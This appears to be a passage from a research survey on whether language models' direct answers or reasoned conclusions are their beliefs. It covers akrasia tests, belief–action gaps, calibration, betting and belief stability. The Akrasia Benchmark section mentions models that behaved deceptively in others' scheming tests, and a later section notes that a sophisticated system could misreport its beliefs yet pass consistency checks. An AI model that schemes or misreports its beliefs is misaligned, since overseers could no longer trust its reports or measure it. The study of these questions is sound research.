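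Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found clearer mismatches. They defined logical operations, some under invented names such as "ZENT", by listing the result for every combination of true and false. The models then evaluated chains of these operations. On 450 chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, all after correct written steps. On another 300 chains, it made 34 errors. Each time, it worked out "True" at the last step and then answered "False".

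Unlucky token choices don't explain these errors. Claude made them about as often when the software always picked the most likely token (57 in 900) as when it picked much more freely (51 in 900). In a convincing candidate for akrasia, the contrary answer must be the more likely one, and these errors meet that requirement. They weren't completely stable, though, since fewer than half of the original 31 recurred when Rao and colleagues repeated those questions with the software always picking the most likely token.

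Copying is also a poor explanation for the answer in Rao's experiment, because a model that copied the nearest result would have answered "True". Models do tend to repeat an answer that a text states outright. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers replaced only the last line of correct solutions to mathematics problems with a wrong answer. Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered 33 per cent of 200 problems correctly when given the original solutions. Given the altered ones, it answered none correctly and gave the planted answer 47 per cent of the time.

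The errors could still come from habit or from a failure to use the reasoning text. In all 34 errors in the second set, the model wrongly answered "False", which suggests a default answer that takes over in long chains. Rao and colleagues also showed Claude its 31 faulty responses in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. It was right every time, so the conclusion was readable in the text, but the model hadn't used it when it answered. The new conversations involved new instances, however, so they don't show that the original instance still judged the answer to be "True" when it wrote "False". The model also had no incentive to answer against its conclusion, so these errors look more like the mistake of a person who adds up a bill correctly and then writes down a different total.

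### The Akrasia Benchmark

In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) tries to measure weakness of will in language models. Yang's Akrasia Benchmark has 132 questions drawn from simple facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model first answers a plain version of a question, such as one about the capital of France. If the answer is right, Yang checks whether the model still answers correctly under three other conditions. The main results cover Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, each tested with four ways of picking tokens.

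| Condition | Change to the question | Share of answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Different wording | 0.99–1.00 |
| Temporal | About 250 tokens of filler before it | 0.98–1.00 |
| Temptation | Pressure towards a wrong answer | 0.83–0.97 |

The temptations were social pressure ("Many people say it's London"), a multiple-choice question with a decoy, and a negated question ("It's not Paris, is it?"). With 132 questions, a score of 0.83 means at most 22 slips and a score of 0.97 means about four. Yang calls the method coarse and far too simple, and says the benchmark is already too easy.

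The synonym and temporal conditions are useful controls, because they show that rewording and distraction alone rarely change the answers. The temptations, however, may not cause weakness of will. A claim that many people say "London" is testimony, though poor, and if the model believes that claim, it has changed its mind. A negated question can confuse a model about what "no" would mean. Across models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, the larger ones resisted social pressure better but did slightly worse on negated questions, so the three temptations probably don't test a single capacity for self-control.

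The models also slip from one short answer to another. No model reasons its way to "Paris" and then says "London", so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a direct answer or a reasoned conclusion is the belief. A correct first answer doesn't show that the model still judges "Paris" to be right when it gives the second. A researcher could ask again after the pressure has gone. If the model returned to "Paris" and described "London" as a mistake, that would be better evidence that it had held its judgment throughout.

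Yang also asked 11 models whether, all things considered, scheming is the best course of action, and all 11 answered no. Because some of these models had behaved deceptively in other researchers' tests, Yang sees strong evidence of akrasia. But the answers and the behaviour come from different conversations, and a model can reject scheming in general without classifying its own conduct as scheming.

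### Beliefs and actions in agents

A model can also act badly because it has misread its situation. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that earlier studies reporting a knowing–doing gap often can't distinguish misreading from a failure to act on a correct reading, because they compare the model with an ideal player that has extra information. *STOCKTAKE* uses an ideal player that sees only what the model sees.

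Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, made the separation in a small maze. The model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, choosing one of four directions at each of 3,194 steps. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it usually made. The belief–action gap is then

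(expected value of the best move, given the model's beliefs) − (expected value of the move it made)

Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent chance that the model thinks it is at one position and a 20 per cent chance that it thinks it is at another. Moving right is worth 2 from the first position and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 1.6. Moving up is worth 1 from either position. If the model moves up, the gap in expected value is 0.6.

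The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. But the probes located the model less precisely after reasoning, so a more precise internal representation of the maze doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

This comparison appears to favour reasoned actions, since they fit the model's estimated beliefs and values better, and interpretationists and dispositionalists both look for that kind of fit. But the estimates of value were weak, predicting only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, where guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. The large gap before reasoning may mean only that the method could find no pattern in the forced moves, not that the model was acting against anything it believed.

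Other results from the maze come closer to akrasia. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points to find the model's preferred move, and asked it separately about its surroundings. The preference changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of the model's answers about the current state remained correct. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in one direction but still moved that way. However, a model can know where the walls are without having judged which move is best. The reports also came from separate queries, so the instance that hit the wall had not written that the way was blocked.

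The model did respond strongly to its text. When the researchers added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, it always switched if its probability for the move it originally made was below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Failure to use earlier text is therefore unlikely to explain a conflicting answer when the model has just written its conclusion in plain words. That explanation is more plausible when the relevant fact was only in the model's internal state or several paragraphs back.

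Agolli distinguishes information that a researcher can recover from a system, information that shapes which conclusions the system reaches and keeps, and information that the system can use in judgments about itself. A probe shows only that information can be recovered. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) goes somewhat further, because it also reports a gap between belief and action for estimates the model has stated. But it counts any failure to turn an accessible estimate into the best action as a belief–action gap, even if the estimate never reaches the part of the computation that chooses the action. A system could therefore show such a gap without having made any judgment about what to do.

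Reasoning sometimes almost removes the difference in accuracy between a model's judgments and its actions. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgments about whether a task needs an outside tool with whether they use one. On tasks that all needed tools, the judgments were more accurate than the actions by 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and by 1.96 points for the version that reasons first. There could still be many mismatches in both directions when the difference is near zero, but the drop suggests that the ordinary version had correct judgments available that it didn't use when it acted directly.

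### Values in reasoning and in advice

Reasoning can also make a model's behaviour match its statements less closely. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each, they first asked a model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition. The model then wrote one reply immediately and another after four steps of reasoning. A second model identified the values expressed in each text.

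Rakshit and colleagues measured how well stated values matched expressed ones, using a score averaged across the three labels. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.451 for immediate replies and 0.422 for reasoned ones. On a sample of 500 situations, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B (0.477 to 0.432) and Qwen3-8B (0.442 to 0.399), but raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash (0.477 to 0.498).

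They call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the model's behaviour into line with its values. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power or stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. It more often kept security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later stages of training may favour safe and socially acceptable replies, which would be a habit in the sense used here.

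But a model can omit a value from its reply without acting against its own judgment. Suppose someone asks a good adviser whether to leave a steady job for a more exciting one. She might consider the excitement, decide that the rent matters more, and write only about the rent. The scoring would record that excitement had disappeared, although she did what she thought best. The experiment would show akrasia only if the model concluded in its reasoning that its reply should encourage a value, and then discouraged that value in the reply.

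The drop after reasoning may have another cause. The models seem to have stated their values without reasoning first, so their immediate replies may match those values better because both are direct answers. The researchers could test this by having the models reason before stating their values. If the reasoned replies then matched better, the experiment would show two consistent sets of responses, one direct and one reasoned, rather than a failure to act on a judgment.

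### Answering questions that have no answer

In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific questions with a hidden flaw. In one, a pile of cards contains 543 clubs, and Jake takes 561 of them and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. When asked instead whether the question had a problem, it pointed out that Jake had taken more cards than there were.

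Ahn and colleagues asked four models 1,000 flawed questions in three ways. The figures are the percentages of questions in which each model identified a problem.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 34.9 | 14.0 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Answer it, with a hint that there may be a problem | 48.6 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 40.1 |
| Say whether there is a problem | 88.1 | 90.8 | 75.2 | 95.0 |

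The last row probably overstates how well the models could detect flaws. Every question in this test was flawed, so a model that always reported a problem would score 100. When Pradhan and Goley asked models to review statistical claims, the models criticised the valid ones too. Repeating the same three requests with sound questions would show how many of the detections in the last row were real.

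Even a model that detected every flawed question wouldn't be akratic here, because it gives its judgment and its answer in response to separate prompts. When GPT-4 wrote "93", it hadn't judged that the question was impossible. Habit explains these results well. Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4's responses by hand. In about 35 per cent, GPT-4 had done the arithmetic without checking that the situation made sense, and in about 25 per cent it had answered the part that could be answered. They also trained a Qwen model on its own verdicts and answers so that it would decide whether a question was sound before answering it. It then answered far fewer flawed questions. The training changed the point at which the model used knowledge it already had.

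*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models compare two things, such as which of two rivers is longer. For smaller models, superficial cues like fame and the order of the names predicted the choice better than the model's own numerical estimates did. Chain of thought made models of every size rely more on their estimates.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

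Suppose the letter model's reasoning about the two people ends with "so they had never met", but its answer is "yes". A researcher could save the text up to the answer and rerun the last step, changing one thing at a time.

1. *Repeat the conclusion immediately before the answer.* If the model now says "no", it had probably failed to use the earlier text.
2. *Ask whether the two were strangers.* The argument now supports "yes". A model with a habit of saying "yes" would give that answer again, and the mismatch would disappear without any change in the reasoning. A habit of assuming that people in letters know each other would produce "no".
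3. *Add an irrelevant "yes" or "no" near the end*, for instance in a quotation from the letter. If the answer follows the added word, the model is copying.
4. *Leave everything unchanged and continue the conversation.* The researcher asks what the letter shows and has the model draft a reply for its recipient. If the model defends "yes" and writes as if to a friend, it has changed its mind. If it says "no" and writes as if to a stranger, its judgment probably survived the contrary answer.

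The same changes would work on Claude's logic errors, where the reasoning is easy to check. For example, asking Claude if the final value is false would show whether it favours the word "False" or the claim that the value is false.

If the mismatch persisted through the first three changes and the model went back to "no" in the fourth, the mismatch would be hard to explain as a copying error, a verbal habit or a failure to use the text. A habit of assuming acquaintance could still be causing it, but that wouldn't rule out akrasia, since people's weaknesses are often habits too. The fourth test matters most because it checks whether the model still holds the judgment that its answer contradicts.

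None of this would show what pulled the model towards "yes". To find out, researchers could combine Yang's temptations with Wang's labelled conclusions. The model would reason, record its conclusion on a separate line, and then face social pressure or a reward for giving the other answer. If stronger pressure produced more contrary answers while the model kept saying its recorded conclusion was right, its answers and its judgment would be responding to different things. Agolli's double dissociation also requires a change in the evidence that shifts the judgment but not the answer.

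## Experiments on whether one belief predicts many answers

Interpretationists and dispositionalists expect a belief to show in much of what its holder says and does. If a language model's direct answer or its reasoned conclusion is its belief, that answer should therefore help us predict what the model says and does elsewhere. Whichever of the two predicts more is the better candidate for the model's belief.

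The test makes sense only if a model's answers are consistent enough for a single belief to predict them, so researchers have to check that first.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder checked this for nine models, using 500 cases from each of three subjects.

- *Kidney disease*: the model reads the profile of a real patient from a US health survey. The unknown fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
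- *Werewolf*: it reads part of the transcript of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown fact is whether a particular player is one.
- *Social science*: it reads a description of a survey experiment with two conditions. The unknown fact is whether the average result was higher in the first.

Each case came with 16 separate questions for the model. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, with the answer to be given as a number, as a range, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these set no terms for the decision. Of the remaining 12, four gave a probability at which the model should act, four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse a missed case would be than a false alarm.

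The terms of each bet matched a screening threshold. Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of being ill, and a bet wins 4 points if she is ill and loses 1 point if she isn't. On average the bet is worth 0.20 × 4 − 0.80 × 1 = 0 points. A model that tries to win points should therefore accept the bet for the same patients it would screen if told to screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of being ill.

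Smolin and Wilder then supposed that the model has one hidden degree of belief about each case, a number *z* between 0 and 1, and that every answer depends on the case only through *z*. For the yes-or-no decisions, the formula is

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here *a* = 1 means the model acts, for instance by screening the patient. The logit of a probability *p* is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each decision has its own α and β. Together they determine the degree of belief at which the model is as likely to act as not, and β alone determines how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. β must be positive, so a stronger belief cannot make the model less likely to act.

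If α is 2.77 and β is 2, the formula amounts to

odds of screening = 16 × (odds of disease)²

When *z* is 0.10, the odds of disease are 1/9, the odds of screening are 16/81, and the model screens about 16 per cent of the time. When *z* is 0.30, it screens about 75 per cent of the time. The turning point is at 0.20. A less decisive model with the same turning point but a β of 0.5 would screen 40 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.10 and 57 per cent when *z* is 0.30.

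Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to estimate α and β for each decision. Because *z* can't be observed, they inferred it on new cases from the three answers about likelihood, then used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the likelihood answers from the decisions in the same way.

### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases in which the model had answered differently and counting how often *z* ranked them correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and *z* explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models.

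One number per case also seems to be enough. When Smolin and Wilder allowed two hidden numbers, or a more flexible curve in place of the formula, the predictions hardly improved. For the strongest models, they could estimate α and β from two of the subjects and still accurately predict decisions in the third.

Asking 16 questions is usually unnecessary. In the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, if the full set of answers scored 0.90, the stated probability would have to score more than 0.86.

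Answers that look inconsistent may still come from one belief. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60 per cent chance but declines a bet on it at two to one. It may have two conflicting beliefs, or one belief and a reluctance to bet. A general reluctance would appear in the formula as a lower α for bets, with *z* unchanged. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, among the strongest models tested, showed little of this difference.

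The kidney and Werewolf prompts require the model to give its reasoning first, so the results for those subjects show that a strong model's reasoned conclusions agree with one another, even though it writes new reasoning for every question. This agreement is a good reason to take reasoned conclusions seriously as beliefs. The results don't show whether direct answers would have agreed just as well.

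A sceptic could reply that every prompt about a patient contains the same age and blood pressure history, so even a simple formula with no beliefs would give coordinated answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. They claim only that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what capable models do.

### Branching the reasoning

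If the model's belief were fixed by its weights and the question, it wouldn't matter which reasoning the model happened to write. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

1. They chose 30 cases from each subject and had the model reason about each case five times, without asking it to commit to a number.
2. After each of the five texts, they asked for a probability five times, starting afresh from the end of the text. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 probabilities per model and subject.
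3. For each case, they measured how much of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the five texts.

The share was typically about half. The letter example has almost the same share. "No" has a probability of 0.80 across all the reasoned runs, 0.96 after the stiff greeting and 0.32 after the private joke. Its variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the part due to the difference between the two sorts of reasoning is

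0.75 × (0.96 − 0.80)² + 0.25 × (0.32 − 0.80)² ≈ 0.077

which is 48 per cent of 0.16.

The figure covers only variation within a case, so we can't conclude from it that half of a model's belief comes from its weights and half from its reasoning. A model might give one patient about a 3 per cent chance of disease and another about 60 per cent, whatever reasoning it wrote. The calculation leaves out such differences between patients, which may be much larger than the differences between texts.

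In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder wrote 20 reasoning texts per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. They predicted some answers first from other answers given after the same text, and then from answers given after a different text about the same case. Predictions from the same text were generally better, sometimes by a lot, but predictions from a different text were still useful.

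This suggests attributing beliefs both to the model and to each instance of it. To predict what the letter model will say in a new conversation, one would use the model's belief, its average over many pieces of reasoning, which leans towards "no". But if the conversation has already dwelt on the private joke, the model will say "yes" 68 per cent of the time, so predicting its next answer requires the belief of that instance. Adding a sixth branch with no reasoning would show whether direct answers fall within the range of the reasoned ones.

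*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that a model's probabilities often broke the laws of probability when researchers collected them in separate conversations, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. This fits the idea that the instance, rather than the model, holds the beliefs. However, a model's earlier answers in a dialogue are in its context, so it may simply generate new ones that match. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem in their main experiment by asking each question separately.

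### Decisions that don't follow the stated probability

If a stated probability is the model's belief, it should reflect everything the model knows about the matter that affects its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. Asked separately for a diagnosis, the model diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the 100. If 20 of those 40 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 60, the model's decisions distinguish sick patients from healthy ones better than its stated probability does, so it must have used information that the probability didn't include.

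Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though mostly by small margins. Knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

Their other test was whether a model becomes more inclined to diagnose a disease as its stated probability rises. The evidence for this was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on childhood fevers clearly violated the rule. Stated probabilities therefore capture some, but not all, of what guides the models' decisions. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests.

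Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger mismatches. They asked seven models about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had the models bet on the same events at given market odds. Someone who thinks an event has a probability *p*, when the market says *m* and *p* is higher, should bet on it. One standard rule is to stake this share of one's money:

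(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

With *p* = 0.554 and *m* = 0.454, the stake is about 18 per cent. A model may be bad at this calculation, so Pal and colleagues also ran a simpler check of whether it bet on the right side. No model did so more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the experiment, and in many versions the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. They could see the market odds when they bet but not when they gave their own estimates, so they might reasonably have moved their estimates towards the market's. But a model that moved from 0.70 part of the way towards 0.45 would still have an estimate above 0.45, which would explain a smaller bet but not a bet on the opposite side. The models mostly kept betting on the same side when the researchers changed the rule for how much to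 value their winnings. They seem to have acted on a fairly stable view, but the researchers' measures of belief didn't capture it.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations, that the measures may be poor or that the models may have no fixed degree of confidence that governs their decisions. In another of their experiments, the results depended heavily on the measure. They told models that an answer was wrong and recorded whether the models kept it. A consistent model should keep its answers more often when it is more confident in them, and would score 1. A score of 0 would mean that confidence had no relationship to whether the model kept its answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they measured its confidence by how often it gave the same answer in 100 runs. It scored 0.04 when they instead asked it whether its answer was true and used the probabilities of the letters T and F. Gemma 2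 9B scored 0.57 with the first measure and 0.76 with the second.

Part of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder probably comes from the choice of models, since Pal and colleagues tested older ones. Another part comes from how the studies defined success. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the ideal bet, whereas Smolin and Wilder allowed each kind of decision its own threshold. A model that bet only at unusually good odds would look irrational by the first standard but predictable by the second. Predictability seems the better standard for studying belief, since a cautious gambler still has beliefs about which horse will win.

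Studies of when models decline to answer show a similar pattern. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was often informative, but that they kept answering when mistakes carried a heavy penalty and abstaining would have been better. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four non-reasoning models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to the answer. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. The two results are compatible because, in Smolin and Wilder's terms, *z* can affect whether a model answers even if α doesn't change with the penalty as it should.

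Reasoning models sometimes do better. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models had to choose what to test next as results came in. Their stated beliefs correlated well with their choices, although the models overreacted to new data.

### Breaking the rules of probability

Some researchers test whether a model's beliefs change correctly when it receives evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds of one hypothesis against another should change by the logarithm of the ratio between the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis and its probability under the second. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* measured how closely models trained only to predict text followed this rule. The larger and more capable models followed it more closely.

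However, following Bayes' rule doesn't always improve results. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly perfect Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong, so correct calculations from them give poor answers.

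An invented example shows how this can happen. A model thinks that 10 per cent of patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 10 per cent of the healthy. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a positive test has a 50 per cent chance of being ill:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.50

In fact, the test is positive for 30 per cent of healthy people, and the correct answer is 25 per cent. If the model directly answers "30 per cent", it contradicts its own assumptions but is closer to the truth than if it had followed them.

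It is then unclear which number the model believes. The calculated 50 per cent follows from its other statements. The 30 per cent might guide its treatment of the patient, and might come from similar cases in its training data. A direct answer could have the same advantage over careful reasoning from false premises. Coherence with a model's other statements is therefore some evidence of belief, but a better test is which number its decisions follow.

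Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. Its probability that a patient had a disease should equal the average of its probabilities given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, weighted by how likely the model rated each value. The models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical method trained on the true frequencies. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this check.

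### Beliefs that survive other information

A belief should also be stable. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory holds that a belief must remain sufficiently probable when one supposes anything else that one doesn't reject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) treats this stability as a matter of degree. In its example, a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile.

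For a claim *P*, they define *graded belief stability* as

γ(*P*) = (number of other claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other claims *x*)

The other claims are those the model does not disbelieve, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If the probability of *P* stays above *t* for 176 out of 200 such claims, the stability of *P* is 0.88. To estimate the probabilities, Dies and colleagues used a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. They applied it to single statements and to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". They set *t* to the lowest probability of truth among the statements the probe had sorted as true.

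Dies and colleagues tested 12 models on three subjects. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's strength alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models on beliefs of equal strength, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject.

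In an earlier test called P-StaT, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models give up true beliefs when they encounter statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" (*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*). In one version, they retrained a probe with these statements labelled as true and checked whether it still classified real truths as true. In the other, they put 100 of these statements before a question about a real statement and took the model's most likely one-letter answer, so this version tested direct answers.

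They report the beliefs that models gave up as a share of all the true statements in the test. That makes subjects hard to compare, because a model can't give up a belief it never had. The table uses their counts to show the share of true statements the models accepted at first, and the share of those the models then gave up.

| Subject | Accepted at first, probe | Given up, probe | Accepted at first, direct answer | Given up, direct answer |
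|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 94% | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| Uses of medicines | 77% | 6% | 41% | 66% |
| Word meanings | 70% | 47% | 40% | 53% |

The direct answers were much less stable than the probe's classifications, and fewer of them were correct to begin with. This counts against treating a one-letter answer as a reliable record of what a model believes. However, the comparison isn't quite fair to direct answers, because retraining the probe changes the researchers' classifier but not the model. A "belief" given up in that version of the experiment shows only that the model represents real and invented statements in similar ways.

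Dies, Maynard and colleagues explain the differences between subjects mainly by familiarity. Models have probably read a great deal about where cities are and less about what particular drugs treat. Words have flexible meanings, so an invented definition such as "Dostab is a scencer" is hard to tell from a real definition of a rare word. Familiar fiction changed models' beliefs less than invented statements did. A model was less likely to give up its beliefs about real cities if it had just read that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean.

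Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because which subject is least stable depends on the test. Word meanings were by far the least stable in the first version of P-StaT, but medicines were slightly less stable by the graded measure and in the direct answers. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad also found that different models tended to have unusually fragile beliefs about the same statements. The models may have learned from similar texts, but the statements or the probes could also have caused this pattern.

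How long a model considers a question can affect stability too. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted at first, even though it received no new evidence.

Researchers have not yet used either measure to compare direct answers with reasoned conclusions, but they could use graded stability. Suppose the letter model accepts or leaves open 50 other claims about the letter. Suppose also that before any reasoning, "they had met" stays above the threshold for 20 of them, a stability of 0.40, and that after reasoning, "they had never met" stays above it for 45, a stability of 0.90. The reasoned conclusion would then look more like a belief than the direct answer. A model may just repeat a conclusion that is already in its text, so researchers would have to remove any sentence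 that states the conclusion outright.

### Predicting decisions from each kind of answer

Researchers could compare direct answers with reasoned conclusions by predicting the same decisions from each. Smolin and Wilder's method would need only a few changes to do this.

1. Ask every question about each case in two ways, forcing a direct answer in one conversation and asking for reasoning first in another. With 500 cases and 16 questions, this takes 16,000 responses per subject.
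2. Infer one degree of belief from the direct answers to the three likelihood questions, and another from the reasoned answers to them.
3. Use each to predict the 13 decisions, including both those the model made directly and those it made after reasoning.
4. Check whether either degree of belief still improves the predictions once the other is known.

The third step matters because the model's tendency to write similar arguments each time could by itself make reasoned answers predict reasoned decisions. Likewise, direct answers might predict direct decisions only because both come from the same habits. So the most informative results are those where direct answers predict reasoned decisions, or reasoned answers predict direct decisions. The table shows three invented patterns of results, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

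| Pattern | Direct answer, direct decision | Direct answer, reasoned decision | Reasoned answer, direct decision | Reasoned answer, reasoned decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

In pattern A, the reasoned conclusion predicts even the decisions that the model makes without reasoning, so it is the better candidate for the belief, and the direct answer would be a noisy version of it. In pattern B, the direct answer is the better candidate, and reasoning mostly adds noise. Pattern C would support fragmentation, since each kind of answer would predict only the decisions made the same way, with or without reasoning.

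The betting experiment by Pal and colleagues comes close to this comparison. They measured a model's belief about each event both from the probabilities of T and F when they asked for a single letter and from the probability it gave after analysing the question. They compared both measures with the same bets, and neither predicted them well. Under one of the two betting rules, most models' bets were further from the ideal, by either measure, than if they had bet nothing.

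Averaged over all the experiments, the letter probabilities matched behaviour somewhat better than stated probabilities did, with scores of 0.47 and 0.36. The two averages cover different tasks, so the difference isn't evidence that the direct answer is the model's belief. Outside the betting experiment, the models also gave the letter after an answer that they could have reached by reasoning. In the betting experiment, the models could reason before they bet, so it doesn't test how well either measure predicts decisions made without reasoning.

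Pal and colleagues found one small effect of discouraging reasoning. When they told three open-weight models to answer succinctly and without extended reasoning, the models' confidence became a better guide to which answers they would keep under challenge. The average score rose by 0.10 when the researchers measured confidence from repeated runs and by 0.02 when they used letter probabilities. But the 0.10 average combines changes ranging from −0.45 to +0.86 across individual models and tests, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

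Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning, but each level seems to have applied to both its stated probabilities and its decisions. Their results therefore roughly compare direct answers with direct decisions, and reasoned answers with reasoned decisions. Knowing the decision reduced the prediction error by 6 per cent at minimal reasoning and 5 per cent at high, a difference well within the margin of error. An earlier project, described in *measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, tried to track how beliefs change as a model reasons, but its first experiments couldn't measure this in older models.

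The full comparison requires many cases in which a model's direct and reasoned answers conflict. Smolin and Wilder kept about 100 of each subject's 500 cases for testing their predictions. If the two answers conflicted in a tenth of those, only about ten cases would help to decide between them.
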